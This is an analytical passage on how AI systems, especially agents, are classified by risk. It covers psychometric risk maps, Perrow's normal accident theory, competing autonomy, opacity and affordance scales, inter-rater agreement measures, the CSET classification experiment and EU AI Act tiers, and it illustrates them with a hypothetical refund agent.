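| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Kills many at once | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Well known to science | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Some relations between average ratings disappear when individuals are compared. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, analysed 131 people's ratings of 13 risks in Norfolk, England. Across the 13 risks, average ratings of unfairness and unacceptability had a correlation of 0.78. The same relation held between individuals for only four risks, where the people who thought the risk more unfair also thought it less acceptable. Averages can also hide disagreement. Accidents in the home averaged 3.0 out of 5 for being involuntary, the middle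 of the scale, but 41 people called them voluntary and 38 called them involuntary.

Marris and colleagues also describe a German study of 408 people by Schütz and others, in which two components accounted for 85% of the variance in the average ratings. In individuals' answers, the other ratings explained between 21% and 57% of the variance in personal risk, depending on the hazard. Assuming that a relation between averages also holds for individuals is called the ecological fallacy, and Marris and colleagues suspect that some early interpreters of the psychometric studies committed it.

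In defense of the paradigm, Slovic and colleagues note that careless answers and different habits in using a scale weaken correlations across individuals, and that a scale cannot correlate with anything if everyone gives the same answer. When Gardner and others deliberately recruited 367 people with very different views of nuclear power, including Sierra Club members and nuclear engineers, many of the usual relations reappeared. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* adds that critics often stop averaging ratings and start comparing people instead of hazards at the same time. Each change reduces how much the dimensions explain by a similar amount. *Participant-focused analysis* suggests that the classic model can also account for differences between people once researchers include participants' social and demographic circumstances.

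The map is therefore a reasonable guide to how a group sees different hazards, but a poor guide to what any one person thinks. A company often has only one or two people rating its AI deployments, not 75. Even if averaged ratings of many deployments formed two dimensions, a single reviewer's scores might be mostly noise.

### Other questions, other maps

The researcher chooses the scales, and the factors can only combine those scales. Marris and colleagues included unfairness and harm to future generations among their nine scales. They found three factors, which accounted for 34%, 33% and 24% of the variance. One concerned the consequences of a risk, such as delayed effects and harm to future generations, and another concerned how people come to be exposed, including whether they have a choice. The third was mostly a single scale, how little the people exposed know. Dread correlated with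 all three. Marris and colleagues advise caution because 13 risks are very few for nine scales, but the result at least shows that dread and unknown risk are not always the two axes.

Researchers can also leave the choice of characteristics to the respondents. In a survey described by Slovic and colleagues, Earle and Lindell asked open questions about hazardous factories. Nobody mentioned future generations, although people show concern for them when asked about them in a questionnaire. Johnson and Tversky had people judge directly how similar 18 hazards were. People judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, even though its profile on the usual scales is very different from theirs. Slovic and colleagues conclude from such results that there is "no universal cognitive map".

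A single scale can also combine several questions. In focus groups run by Marris and colleagues, people interpreted "lack of knowledge to those exposed" in three ways: that ignorance is bliss, that knowing more gives people more control, and that governments and companies deliberately withhold what they know. The same people held all three views. A rating of an AI system's opacity could easily mix the last two, since a customer may know little about the refund agent either because nobody can explain it or because the shop prefers not to.

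### Experts and the same two factors

*Rating the Risks*, a report on the Oregon group's surveys, contains the best evidence that the map describes perceptions rather than the hazards themselves. Experts' ratings on the nine scales appeared to produce the same two factors as laypeople's ratings. But the experts' judgments of overall risk followed estimated deaths per year and were unrelated to their ratings on any of the nine scales. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while the experts ranked it 20th.

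The laypeople could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but they also cared about disasters. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, while an official study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 early deaths. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what to count as risk.

The psychologists accepted that no analysis of ratings could settle what to count as risk. Fischhoff and two colleagues built a risk index for energy technologies from a weighted sum of deaths, illness, dread and unknown risk. The ranking of the technologies depended on the weights, and Slovic and colleagues call choosing a definition of risk "a political act". Including dread in the index was also a choice, regardless of what the factor analysis had found. Similarly, reviewers can agree that one AI deployment is more autonomous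 than another and still disagree about which is riskier.

### How people perceive the risks of AI

Recent surveys have not settled whether dread and unknown risk also organise people's views of AI. The closest result to a new set of axes is for robots. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry and colleagues, 2025) found four dimensions in how dangerous people think a robot is: affective states, physical vulnerability, ominousness and cognitive readiness. Its final model also includes a general factor for perceived danger. Scores changed when the researchers varied how fast a robot moved, which is better evidence than correlations alone because it ties the scale to the robot's actual behaviour. Ominousness sounds like dread, but similar names would not prove that the two factors are the same, and none of the four dimensions is obviously unknown risk.

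*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how worried they were about eight possible results of AI, such as losing a job to it or having an AI robot recommend a cancer treatment. The answers can show which worries go together, but they can't reveal separate dimensions of dread and unknown risk because respondents were not asked how new, controllable or well understood each danger is.

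Surveys about worry often produce a simpler pattern than two axes. In *Fear of Technological Hazards*, Pilisuk and Acredolo (1988) asked 452 people about concerns such as contaminated water and nuclear war, and one factor accounted for 50.4% of the variance. That factor separates people who worry a lot about technology from people who worry less. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) also sorts people rather than AI systems. It uses a national Pew Research Center survey to group American adults by their views of AI's risks and benefits, then compares the groups' concerns about road safety.

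A fair test of the older dimensions would ask many people to rate a few dozen AI systems on the nine original scales. None of these four studies did that. Even if the same dimensions appeared again, the ratings would not show how often the refund agent overpays, because they would measure how much customers dread the agent.

### Perrow's two axes

Perrow developed his theory after advising the presidential commission on Three Mile Island. A valve there had stuck open while a light in the control room made it appear closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water the reactor needed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have accidents of this kind however careful their staff are, and he used two properties to identify those systems.

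A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see or understand. It is tightly coupled if its steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, leaving no time to stop a fault from spreading. The refund agent would be tightly coupled if its payments left the bank at once, and less so if they waited until the next morning. Its interactions would become more complex if it relied on a fraud filter that was learning from the agent's past refunds.

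Perrow thought the main danger came from combining complex interactions with tight coupling. Operators facing unexpected interactions need the freedom to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for that, so staff have to follow strict procedures set in advance. An organisation cannot easily demand both improvisation and strict adherence to procedure. On his chart of industries, nuclear and chemical plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Dams are tightly coupled but simpler, and universities are complex but loosely coupled.

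He placed the industries by his own judgment and admitted that there was no reliable way to measure either property. *Operationalizing Normal Accident Theory for Safety-Related Computer Systems*, which looked for usable measures of complexity, notes that critics have called the theory imprecise. The reasoning can also become circular. After an accident, investigators usually find an interaction that nobody had foreseen, and they may then call the system complex because of it. A similar plant that has run safely for decades gets no such investigation and looks simpler. If analysts judge complexity this way, complex systems will have more accidents by definition.

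*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* also points out that a clean record cannot refute the claim that a normal accident is inevitable, because however long a system has run without one, it might still have one tomorrow. It is easier to test whether complex and tightly coupled systems have more accidents than others over the same period, as they should if Perrow was right.

*Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) found very few tests of normal accident theory in the 17 years since the book. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 American oil refineries between 1993 and 1997 and found a statistically significant relation (p = 0.01) between their reliability and the resources available to them. He treats resources as an organisational factor associated with coupling.

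The title of Wolf's paper is too strong for this result. A refinery with more money may have more slack, as Perrow's theory requires, but it can also afford better maintenance and more experienced staff, and almost any theory of accidents predicts that those help. The relation may also be modest. If Wolf's figure came from a simple correlation, a p-value of 0.01 with 70 refineries would correspond to a correlation of about 0.31, which would account for less than 10% of the variance. Because nearly all refineries are complex and tightly coupled by Perrow's standards, comparing them with one another cannot show that that corner of his chart is more dangerous than the other three.

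### Measuring a chosen axis

Perrow's axes have one clear advantage over dread and unknown risk. Researchers can't rotate them arbitrarily, because Perrow explained why coupling and complexity matter separately and why they are worse together. The direction of a computed axis, such as dread, depends on which hazards, scales and people a study included, and researchers name the axis afterwards. But Perrow's theory only defines his axes. Researchers still have to find a way to measure coupling and complexity without looking at the accidents that the axes are supposed to explain.

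Testing Perrow's theory on AI agents is quite feasible. A team could define coupling as the time between an agent's decision and the point when nobody can reverse it, with a shorter time meaning tighter coupling. Complexity could be the number of other automated systems that both influence the agent and respond to what it does. People who had not seen any incident records would score several hundred deployments, including slow and simple ones. The team would then count incidents over the following year, with the same monitoring everywhere, and compare deployments that handle similar numbers of tasks. Perrow's theory predicts that tightly coupled, complex agents will fail more often than one would expect from the separate effects of coupling and complexity. If they do not, the two measures may still be worth recording, but there is no reason to treat these agents as a special class of risk.

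## Do autonomy, opacity and affordances each name one thing?

Perrow gave each of his axes one definition but had no agreed way to measure it. Researchers, by contrast, have many ways to measure the autonomy of AI agents, but base them on different definitions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI, which describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which describes them as systems in which the language model directs its own processes and decides how to use its tools. A program that follows a fixed script all night without supervision fits OpenAI's description better than Anthropic's.

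In psychology, the jingle fallacy, a term E. L. Thorndike used in 1904, is the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. The jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley named in 1927, is the assumption that two things are different because they have different names. An "autonomy" axis is an example of jingle if it covers several properties that can vary separately. Separate axes for "agency" and "affordances" are an example of jangle if both record only which tools an agent has.

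### Autonomy as the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names its five levels after the user's role: operator (L1), collaborator (L2), consultant (L3), approver (L4) and observer (L5). Liu and colleagues use the same levels for ARC's separate autonomy rating.

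Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels to show that the level does not depend on ability. The agent has the same model, tools and computer each time, and the same request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries. At L2, the user and agent edit a plan together, and the user can take over any step. At L3, the user can comment and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over. At L4, the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs approval, for example to get past a login screen. At L5, the agent writes the whole report, and the user can only watch the logs or switch it off.

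Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. For the refund agent, that is arguably the customer who wrote the email. The customer approves nothing and has no off-switch, so none of the five roles fits. If staff are treated as the user instead, the agent seems to be at L4, because they approve refunds above $200.

The proposed test for these levels also conflicts with the definition. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help and rates it L5 if it reaches a pass mark. If it fails, the evaluator adds more help in each round until it passes. Suppose the refund agent, with its approval step switched off, handles 92% of test refunds correctly. With the same design, it is at L5 if the pass mark is 90% and at a lower level if the pass mark is 95%. Feng and colleagues write that evaluators should measure the help an agent requests, but their procedure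 measures the help it needs. An overconfident agent may need a lot of help without requesting any.

### Autonomy as something else

The refund agent fits level 3 or 4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. But a rater who treats small and large refunds as separate tasks could place it at level 1, where a system automates a single task and a person directly oversees the others. The scale's lower levels depend on how many tasks the system automates, and the upper ones mainly on how much oversight remains.

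Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), name their levels after the AI's role. Above level 0, which has no AI, these are tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. "Consultant" is below "collaborator" here but above it in Feng and colleagues' list, because there the consultant is the user. The refund agent is probably an "expert", at level 4, because it does most of the work and people contribute some decisions.

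Other researchers rate autonomy by the length or difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines it as how complex a task the agent can reliably handle without human help. One scale based on evaluations by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, runs from tasks that take a person a few minutes (level 1) to tasks that take weeks or months (level 5). Checking a refund takes a few minutes, so the deployment is at level 1, even if the model inside it could work on software for a day. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use task length, but to measure goal complexity. The same measurement therefore counts as autonomy in one framework and goal complexity in another, which risks jangle.

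Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, inspect an agent's source code without running it. They rate applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for agents, as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

- actions, from conversation only to running any code
- environment, from restricted to unrestricted access to the internet and the local computer
- orchestration, which is how freely the agents in a system interact
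- human-in-the-loop, from always consulting a person to never doing so
- observability, from dashboards for users to no logs at all

The refund agent would probably be in the middle on actions, because its payment tool does one specific thing. It would also be in the middle on human-in-the-loop, because it consults staff about some refunds. But if the $200 limit is in the shop's payment system rather than the agent's code, an inspector may find that the agent is set never to wait for a person, and choose "higher".

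Two more scales put the refund agent near the bottom. Presgraves rates systems by how much they initiate on their own, and gives level 1 to a chatbot that responds only when messaged. On Mirsky's scale, a level 3 agent must recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places agents that send email, run commands and manage files at level 2, because they cannot do this reliably. The refund agent hands over large refunds because of a fixed rule, so it would also be at level 2.

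| Scale | What raises the level | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (1–5) | The user has less to do | 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (0–5) | More automated tasks, less oversight | 3 or 4, possibly 1 |
| Morris and colleagues (0–5) | The AI has a larger role | 4 |
| Cihon and colleagues (three levels) | Fewer limits in the code | Middle on two attributes, no overall level |
| Task length (0–5) | Tasks would take a person longer | 1 |
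| Mirsky (0–5) | The agent judges its own limits better | 2 |
| Presgraves (0–5) | The system starts more by itself | 1 |

Two scales disagree if they put two agents in opposite orders. Different numbers alone do not prove disagreement, since 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature. A coding agent might work on day-long tasks but show a programmer its plan and ask about preferences. It would be lower than the refund agent on Feng and colleagues' scale (L3 against L4) but much higher on task length (level 4 against level 1). Renumbering the levels cannot remove that reversal. This pair shows that the two scales have different meanings, but they might still correlate across a large sample.

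### Disagreement within one scheme

Cihon and colleagues published ratings of ten AutoGen applications on all five attributes. One application is clearly at least as autonomous as another if it scores the same or higher on every attribute. That holds for only 20 of the 45 pairs, including two pairs with identical scores. In the other 25, each application scores higher than the other on at least one attribute. For example, GPT-Academic always consults a person but lets its agents interact without a fixed limit, while Composio never does but follows a predetermined sequence.

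Observability causes more than half of these conflicts, and without it 11 pairs remain. Many people would call missing logs opacity rather than autonomy. A framework that used these ratings alongside a separate opacity axis would count the missing logs twice, which would partly explain any correlation between the two axes.

Some frameworks divide autonomy into separate ratings. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives an agent a capability level, which informs but does not determine the level of autonomy a company allows it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates who must approve an action from how far the agent's actions can reach. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency in a similar way. In their example, an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps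 asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. These distinctions reduce the risk of jingle, since an agent can be high on one property and low on another.

### The older dispute about levels of automation

Engineers who study how people work with machines have argued about such scales for decades. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At low levels the computer offers a person options. At higher levels it acts if the person approves, and at still higher levels it acts unless the person objects. At the top level it acts alone.

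Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split this single scale by type of function. Automation can acquire information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out, and each function can have its own level. One hospital system might diagnose patients automatically and leave treatment to a doctor, while another might leave diagnosis to the doctor but choose and deliver treatment automatically. Deciding which is more automated requires knowing how much a step in diagnosis counts relative to a step in treatment, which ordinal levels do not show.

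In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that researchers should consider dropping levels altogether. They were replying to the engineer David Kaber, who had doubts about the evidence but wanted to refine the levels. Part of their case comes from aviation, where several airlines had trained pilots with a simple hierarchy of automation levels, then concluded that it "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in different combinations. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination without assigning it a level.

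Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether levels of automation predict how well people perform. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments had found that more automation helps while it works but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. Only four of those experiments used participants who were not students, and those four showed little of this pattern. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full-scale simulator. More automation made no clear difference to their routine performance and improved their awareness of the situation, although the theory predicts that awareness would get worse.

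Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber defends levels of automation as handy and says designers have nothing better. Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying or extending the model could address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Sheridan himself is less hopeful, and suggests in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective".

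The defenders' best evidence comes from the same meta-analysis, which found that people coped especially badly with failures when automation had moved from analysing information to choosing actions. But this finding supports a boundary between two types of function more than it supports a single scale of ten levels. The dispute about human performance may not matter to a framework that only decides which AI agents need an audit. Such a framework still faces the airlines' problem, because an AI agent's tools can also be switched on in any combination.

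### Opaque to whom, and about what?

The sociologist Jenna Burrell described three forms of opacity in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016). A company or government may keep its system secret. People may lack the technical skill to understand it, since most cannot read code. Or the system may be so large and complex that even experts with full access cannot follow how it reaches its results, which is common in machine learning.

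A system can be high on one form of opacity and low on another. Suppose a shop decides refunds with six simple rules that it shows to nobody. Secrecy is high and complexity is low, so publishing the rules would solve the problem. A second shop uses a published language model, which is much less secret but far more complex. No single ranking of the two shops by opacity would suit both a customer who wants to see the policy and an engineer who wants to correct an error.

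Technical illiteracy is different because it depends on the person. The same program can be clear to its programmer and opaque to a customer, so an opacity rating for the system alone is incomplete. Cihon and colleagues found a related difficulty with logs, which can help a developer fix an agent but give its users almost no information.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel asked what people need to know and distinguished three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the data and hardware involved.

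The refund agent might pay a customer twice, and its log might show that the order database listed the purchase twice and that the agent paid for each entry. The investigators would then have a good explanation for that run, even though they could not describe the algorithm by which the language model interprets emails. With an old program that pays refunds in order of date, every engineer at the shop may understand the algorithm and the code, but if nobody kept a log, they may never find out why it paid twice last Tuesday.

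Combining Creel's kinds of knowledge with Burrell's obstacles gives nine possible problems, because the algorithm, the code and the log of a run might each be secret, too technical for the person reading it, or too long and complicated for anyone to follow. The remedies differ. A regulator can order a company to hand over its logs but can't make a large neural network simple. Rating a deployment "4 out of 5" for opacity does not show which problem it has. A longer statement, such as "The shop's auditors cannot reconstruct individual refunds because the vendor keeps the logs secret", identifies a problem that somebody can check and fix.

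### Affordances

The word "affordance" comes from the psychologist James Gibson. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979) he used it for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A firm, flat surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult, but it is chest-high to a toddler, who can use it as a table. An affordance in this sense is a relation between an environment and an animal's body and abilities. The psychologist William Warren measured one such relation in 1984. Tall and short people judged that they could climb a step without using their hands if it was up to about 0.88 times the length of their own legs. Someone with 90 cm legs could therefore climb a 75 cm step this way, but someone with 80 cm legs could not.

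Sharkey and colleagues (2023) brought the term "affordances" into AI auditing in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. They use it for the resources and opportunities to influence the world that are available to an AI system, such as internet access, tools or money. They distinguish affordances from capabilities. A system's absolute capabilities are what it could do with any possible set of affordances, and its contextual capabilities are what it can do with those it has now. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its current affordances to get more. For example, an agent with only a web browser might be able to open an account with a payment service.

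This changes Gibson's meaning. In his sense, a database password affords nothing to an agent that cannot write a database query. An auditor's inventory lists the password the same way whichever agent holds it, and the relation between resource and ability appears under contextual capabilities instead. If a company replaces the model inside an agent with a better one and leaves the permissions alone, the agent can do more with the same resources, and an auditor who checks only the inventory will miss the change.

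Skill with tools needs its own measure. Lassiter and Bent describe a Tool Dexterity Index, which adds 1 point for each best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for each misuse and 0.5 for each time the agent ignores a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with six best uses, two misuses and two ignored tools scores (6 − 2 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.3, whether its tools are harmless or dangerous.

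There is some jangle with affordances too, since an auditor's use of the term overlaps heavily with Feng and colleagues' "agency", with "operational reach" in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* and with "action surface" in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "efficacy" is less closely related. They note that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its environment and the "tools and affordances" that developers add. If researchers listed the tools and permissions of a hundred deployments, they could check whether these terms add anything to the list or only rename parts of it.

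### Can permissions form a single line?

An affordance axis needs a way to determine which of two agents has more affordances. This is easy when one agent has all of the other's permissions and some extra ones. For example, an agent that can read email and issue refunds has more than an agent that can only read email. But containment alone can't rank the refund agent against a marketing agent that can read sales figures and message 50,000 customers, because neither set of permissions contains the other. Ranking by containment therefore gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

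As the number of permissions grows, most pairs of permission sets soon become unranked, meaning that neither set contains the other. Ten permissions that an administrator can turn on or off give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets and 523,776 pairs of different sets. When one set contains the other, each permission is in both sets, in neither, or only in the larger one, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Subtracting the 1,024 in which the two sets are identical leaves 58,025 pairs, or 11% of the total. With twenty permissions, the share is below 1%.

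Real deployments may be easier to rank because companies do not choose permissions at random. Most agents that can change a database can probably read it as well. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* makes a similar assumption, since its levels of agency are cumulative and each typically includes what the lower ones allow. Psychologists call a set of yes-or-no items with this property a Guttman scale. Researchers can test for it by listing the permissions of many deployments and counting how often an agent has a "higher" permission without a "lower" one. The more often this happens, the less well a single ranking summarises the permissions, and the more agents at the same level will differ in what they can do.

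Another option is to use a rule that ranks all profiles on a single scale. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) uses the lowest score, so an agent at level 3 for running experiments but level 2 for reasoning is at level 2 overall. ARC in effect uses the highest score. Suppose agent P scores 3, 1 and 1 on three dimensions and agent Q scores 2 on all of them. Q ranks higher by the lowest score and P ranks higher by the highest. The lowest score makes sense for a laboratory agent, which has to be good at every part of the work before it can replace a scientist. The highest score makes sense for judging risk because one dangerous permission is enough to cause serious harm, but it doesn't distinguish an agent with one such permission from an agent with ten.

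An axis is easier to defend if it measures a single consequence. Suppose one agent can make 50 payments a day of up to $200 each, and another can make five of up to $1,000. The first can lose at most $10,000 a day and the second at most $5,000, but the second can lose five times as much in one mistake. Loss per day and loss per mistake can both be measured in dollars, which are equal units, and a shop can choose the one that matters to it, but the term "affordances" doesn't specify which to use.

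An agent that has all of another agent's permissions and more is not necessarily riskier. If the shop gives the refund agent a tool that reverses mistaken payments, the agent has more permissions but may well be safer. The same is true if the shop lets it ask an employee for help. On an axis that counts what an agent can do, both changes would move it towards the dangerous end.

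## Do raters place the same AI system at the same point?

Two autonomy scales can rank AI agents differently because they define autonomy differently. Even with a single scale, two reviewers can read the same definition and give the same agent different levels. If the refund agent's level depends on which reviewer rates it, the decision to audit it does too.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases that two raters rate the same. Suppose two raters each classify the same 100 deployments as high-risk or not. Each calls 10 of them high-risk, including 4 that both call high-risk.

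| | B: high-risk | B: not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| A: high-risk | 4 | 6 |
| A: not high-risk | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 4 + 84 = 88 deployments, which sounds impressive. But most of this agreement arises because both reviewers rarely call anything high-risk. If each had picked 10 deployments at random, they would both say "high-risk" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of deployments and both say "not high-risk" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

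kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, so the reviewers covered only a third of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative kappa means less than that. What the company would notice is closer to the low kappa than to the 88% raw agreement, because the reviewers agreed on only 4 of the 16 deployments that at least one of them called high-risk. Researchers call this share, 25%, the Jaccard index.

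Kappa depends on how common each rating is. If each reviewer had called 50 deployments high-risk and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Comparing kappas from studies of very different material is therefore risky.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. On an ordered scale, a reviewer who says level 3 is closer to one who says level 4 than to one who says level 1, and weighted kappa takes this into account by giving larger disagreements larger penalties:

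weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers each sort the same 90 agents into low, medium and high autonomy, with 30 at each level. They agree on 50 agents and are one level apart on the other 40. Plain kappa for these ratings is 0.33. Weighted kappa is 0.50 if the penalty for a disagreement is the number of levels between the two ratings, and 0.67 if the penalty is the square of that number. Choosing a penalty means deciding how far apart the levels are, which an ordinal scale does not specify.

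Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is estimated from all the ratings pooled. It works with any number of raters, missing ratings, and ordered or unordered levels. For the 100 deployments, alpha is 0.34, almost the same as kappa. Alpha falls below zero when raters use the scale in consistently different ways. If one reviewer gives every agent a 4 and another gives every agent a 5, they never agree, whereas ratings drawn at random from the pool would agree about half the time.

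Many researchers call kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". The labels come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, who admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary.

### The CSET experiment

In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested whether people can consistently apply four such frameworks, which it developed with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken 2021) reports that 361 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk made 1,831 classifications. Each worker used one framework to classify a few systems from short descriptions.

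| Framework | Autonomy levels | Other axes |
|---|---|---|
| A | High, medium, low, none | Impact |
| B | Significant, some, minimal | Impact |
| C | Action, decision, perception | Impact |
| D (early OECD version) | High, medium, low, none | Impact and seven more, such as sector and data structure |

In Framework C, a system with "action" autonomy decides and acts without a person. A system with "decision" autonomy makes a prediction or recommendation that a person has to act on, and one with "perception" autonomy only flags information for a person to evaluate. Impact is high if the system's decision could lead to death or serious harm to rights or national security, medium if it could cause financial harm or a problem that people can contain, and low if it could do little damage.

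The systems included a missile defence system, an iceberg detector, a credit scorer and the Go program AlphaGo Zero. For Frameworks A, B and C, the researchers added decoys without AI, such as an air traffic control centre. Aiken counted a rating as consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level, and as accurate if at least 65% chose the level a small group of experts had settled on.

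Framework C did best of the two-axis versions. Respondents gave five of its eight systems a consistent impact level, but only two a consistent autonomy level. The average respondent matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings and 48% of autonomy ratings. With Framework D, only one of seven systems got a consistent autonomy level. That system predicts drug interactions. The experts had rated its autonomy low, but 76% of respondents rated it medium. The respondents may have been right, because Framework A, which has the same level names, uses "medium" for systems whose predictions a person then judges, and scientists judge this system's predictions. Aiken considers accuracy the weaker of her two measures, partly because the experts had disagreed among themselves.

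Autonomy is one of the most common axes in frameworks for AI agents, so its poor result matters. One likely reason is that to rate autonomy, people have to work out who does what, and the descriptions sometimes left that open. The iceberg detector, for example, automatically enters what it finds in a database that officials later consult. A reader could count that entry as an action or as information for people to evaluate. In contrast, people can often guess a system's impact from its purpose, as with a missile defence system, which obviously puts lives at stake.

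The 65% threshold also allows substantial disagreement. If 65% of respondents choose one level and the rest divide evenly between two others, two respondents picked at random agree only 48% of the time. When Aiken lowered the threshold to a bare majority, the number of consistent autonomy ratings more than doubled for Frameworks B and C and tripled for D. Many systems therefore had an autonomy level that most respondents chose but a large minority did not.

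None of these figures is corrected for chance, but Aiken reports how often pairs of respondents agreed. Agreement ranged from 94% on the impact of the missile defence system (Frameworks B and C) to 28% on the autonomy of two image-analysis systems (Framework A). Respondents guessing among the four autonomy levels would agree at least 25% of the time, so the chance-corrected agreement on those two systems can be no higher than (0.28 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.04.

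### What helped the raters

In the first round of the experiment, 182 people used Framework A. About half also had a rubric, a grid that described each combination of autonomy and impact in two or three sentences. Without the rubric, the average person matched the experts on 43% of ratings. People with the rubric did significantly better. The researchers assigned the rubric at random, so it probably caused the difference. A company can provide a similar rubric at almost no cost.

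Aiken also concludes that descriptive level names such as "action" and "decision" work better than "high" and "medium". The evidence for this is weaker, because Framework A differs from Framework C in much more than its names. A has longer definitions, an extra level and no worked examples, and the researchers tested it three months earlier on a partly different set of systems. Comparing B with C is fairer, because their level definitions are identical word for word in the questionnaire, CSET's *Classifying AI Systems*, and only the names differ. Aiken found that autonomy ratings varied mainly between A and the other two frameworks, so the names alone may have made little difference. The OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, which summarizes the experiment, mentions only "some evidence" for descriptive names.

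The respondents were crowd workers, not professional reviewers. They spent eleven minutes on the survey, and only 13% said they were highly familiar with AI. But familiarity made no significant difference to accuracy, and 11 US government employees who took the same survey had similar trouble, giving consistent ratings for 57% of impact levels and 29% of autonomy levels, although only four to six of them rated each system. The short descriptions are probably a more serious limitation. A reviewer at the shop can open the refund agent's settings and ask the staff how approvals work, while the respondents had only a few sentences. Those who criticised the frameworks most often complained that the definitions were unclear, and the next most common request was for more examples.

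The systems are also old. Most of them do one fixed job, whereas an agent built on a language model may search a database, write an email and make a payment in a single task. Framework C has no rule for rating such mixtures, or for the refund agent's split between small and large refunds. In 2021 the OECD put a similar survey online during its public consultation and collected more than 160 further classifications, but they covered the same systems. A replication with today's agents would need several reviewers with full access to each deployment.

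### Legal risk tiers

AI systems can be hard to classify even by their use, which is mostly how the EU AI Act sorts them. For *AI Act* (2023), researchers at the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 systems while the Act was still a draft. They rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk but could not decide about the other 40%, so the real share of high-risk systems in their sample could have been anything from 18% to 58%. Most of the doubtful cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

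In a later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe applied the Act's final text to 628 German AI startups and left 69 (11%) unclassified. It put about a quarter of the remaining 559 in the high-risk tier. The European Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% is not directly comparable, because it is a share of AI applications, while the institute counted each startup by its riskiest product. The institute also ignored the Act's exemptions for listed systems.

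The drop from 40% to 11% does not prove that the final Act is clearer, since the two studies used different samples and methods. Some systems remained hard to classify because their descriptions lacked a fact, such as whether a system that tracks people's movements on video can also identify them. For others, the tier depends on the customer. Software that predicts when a machine will need repairs may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, which is part of critical infrastructure, so no single tier is correct for a startup that sells it to both.

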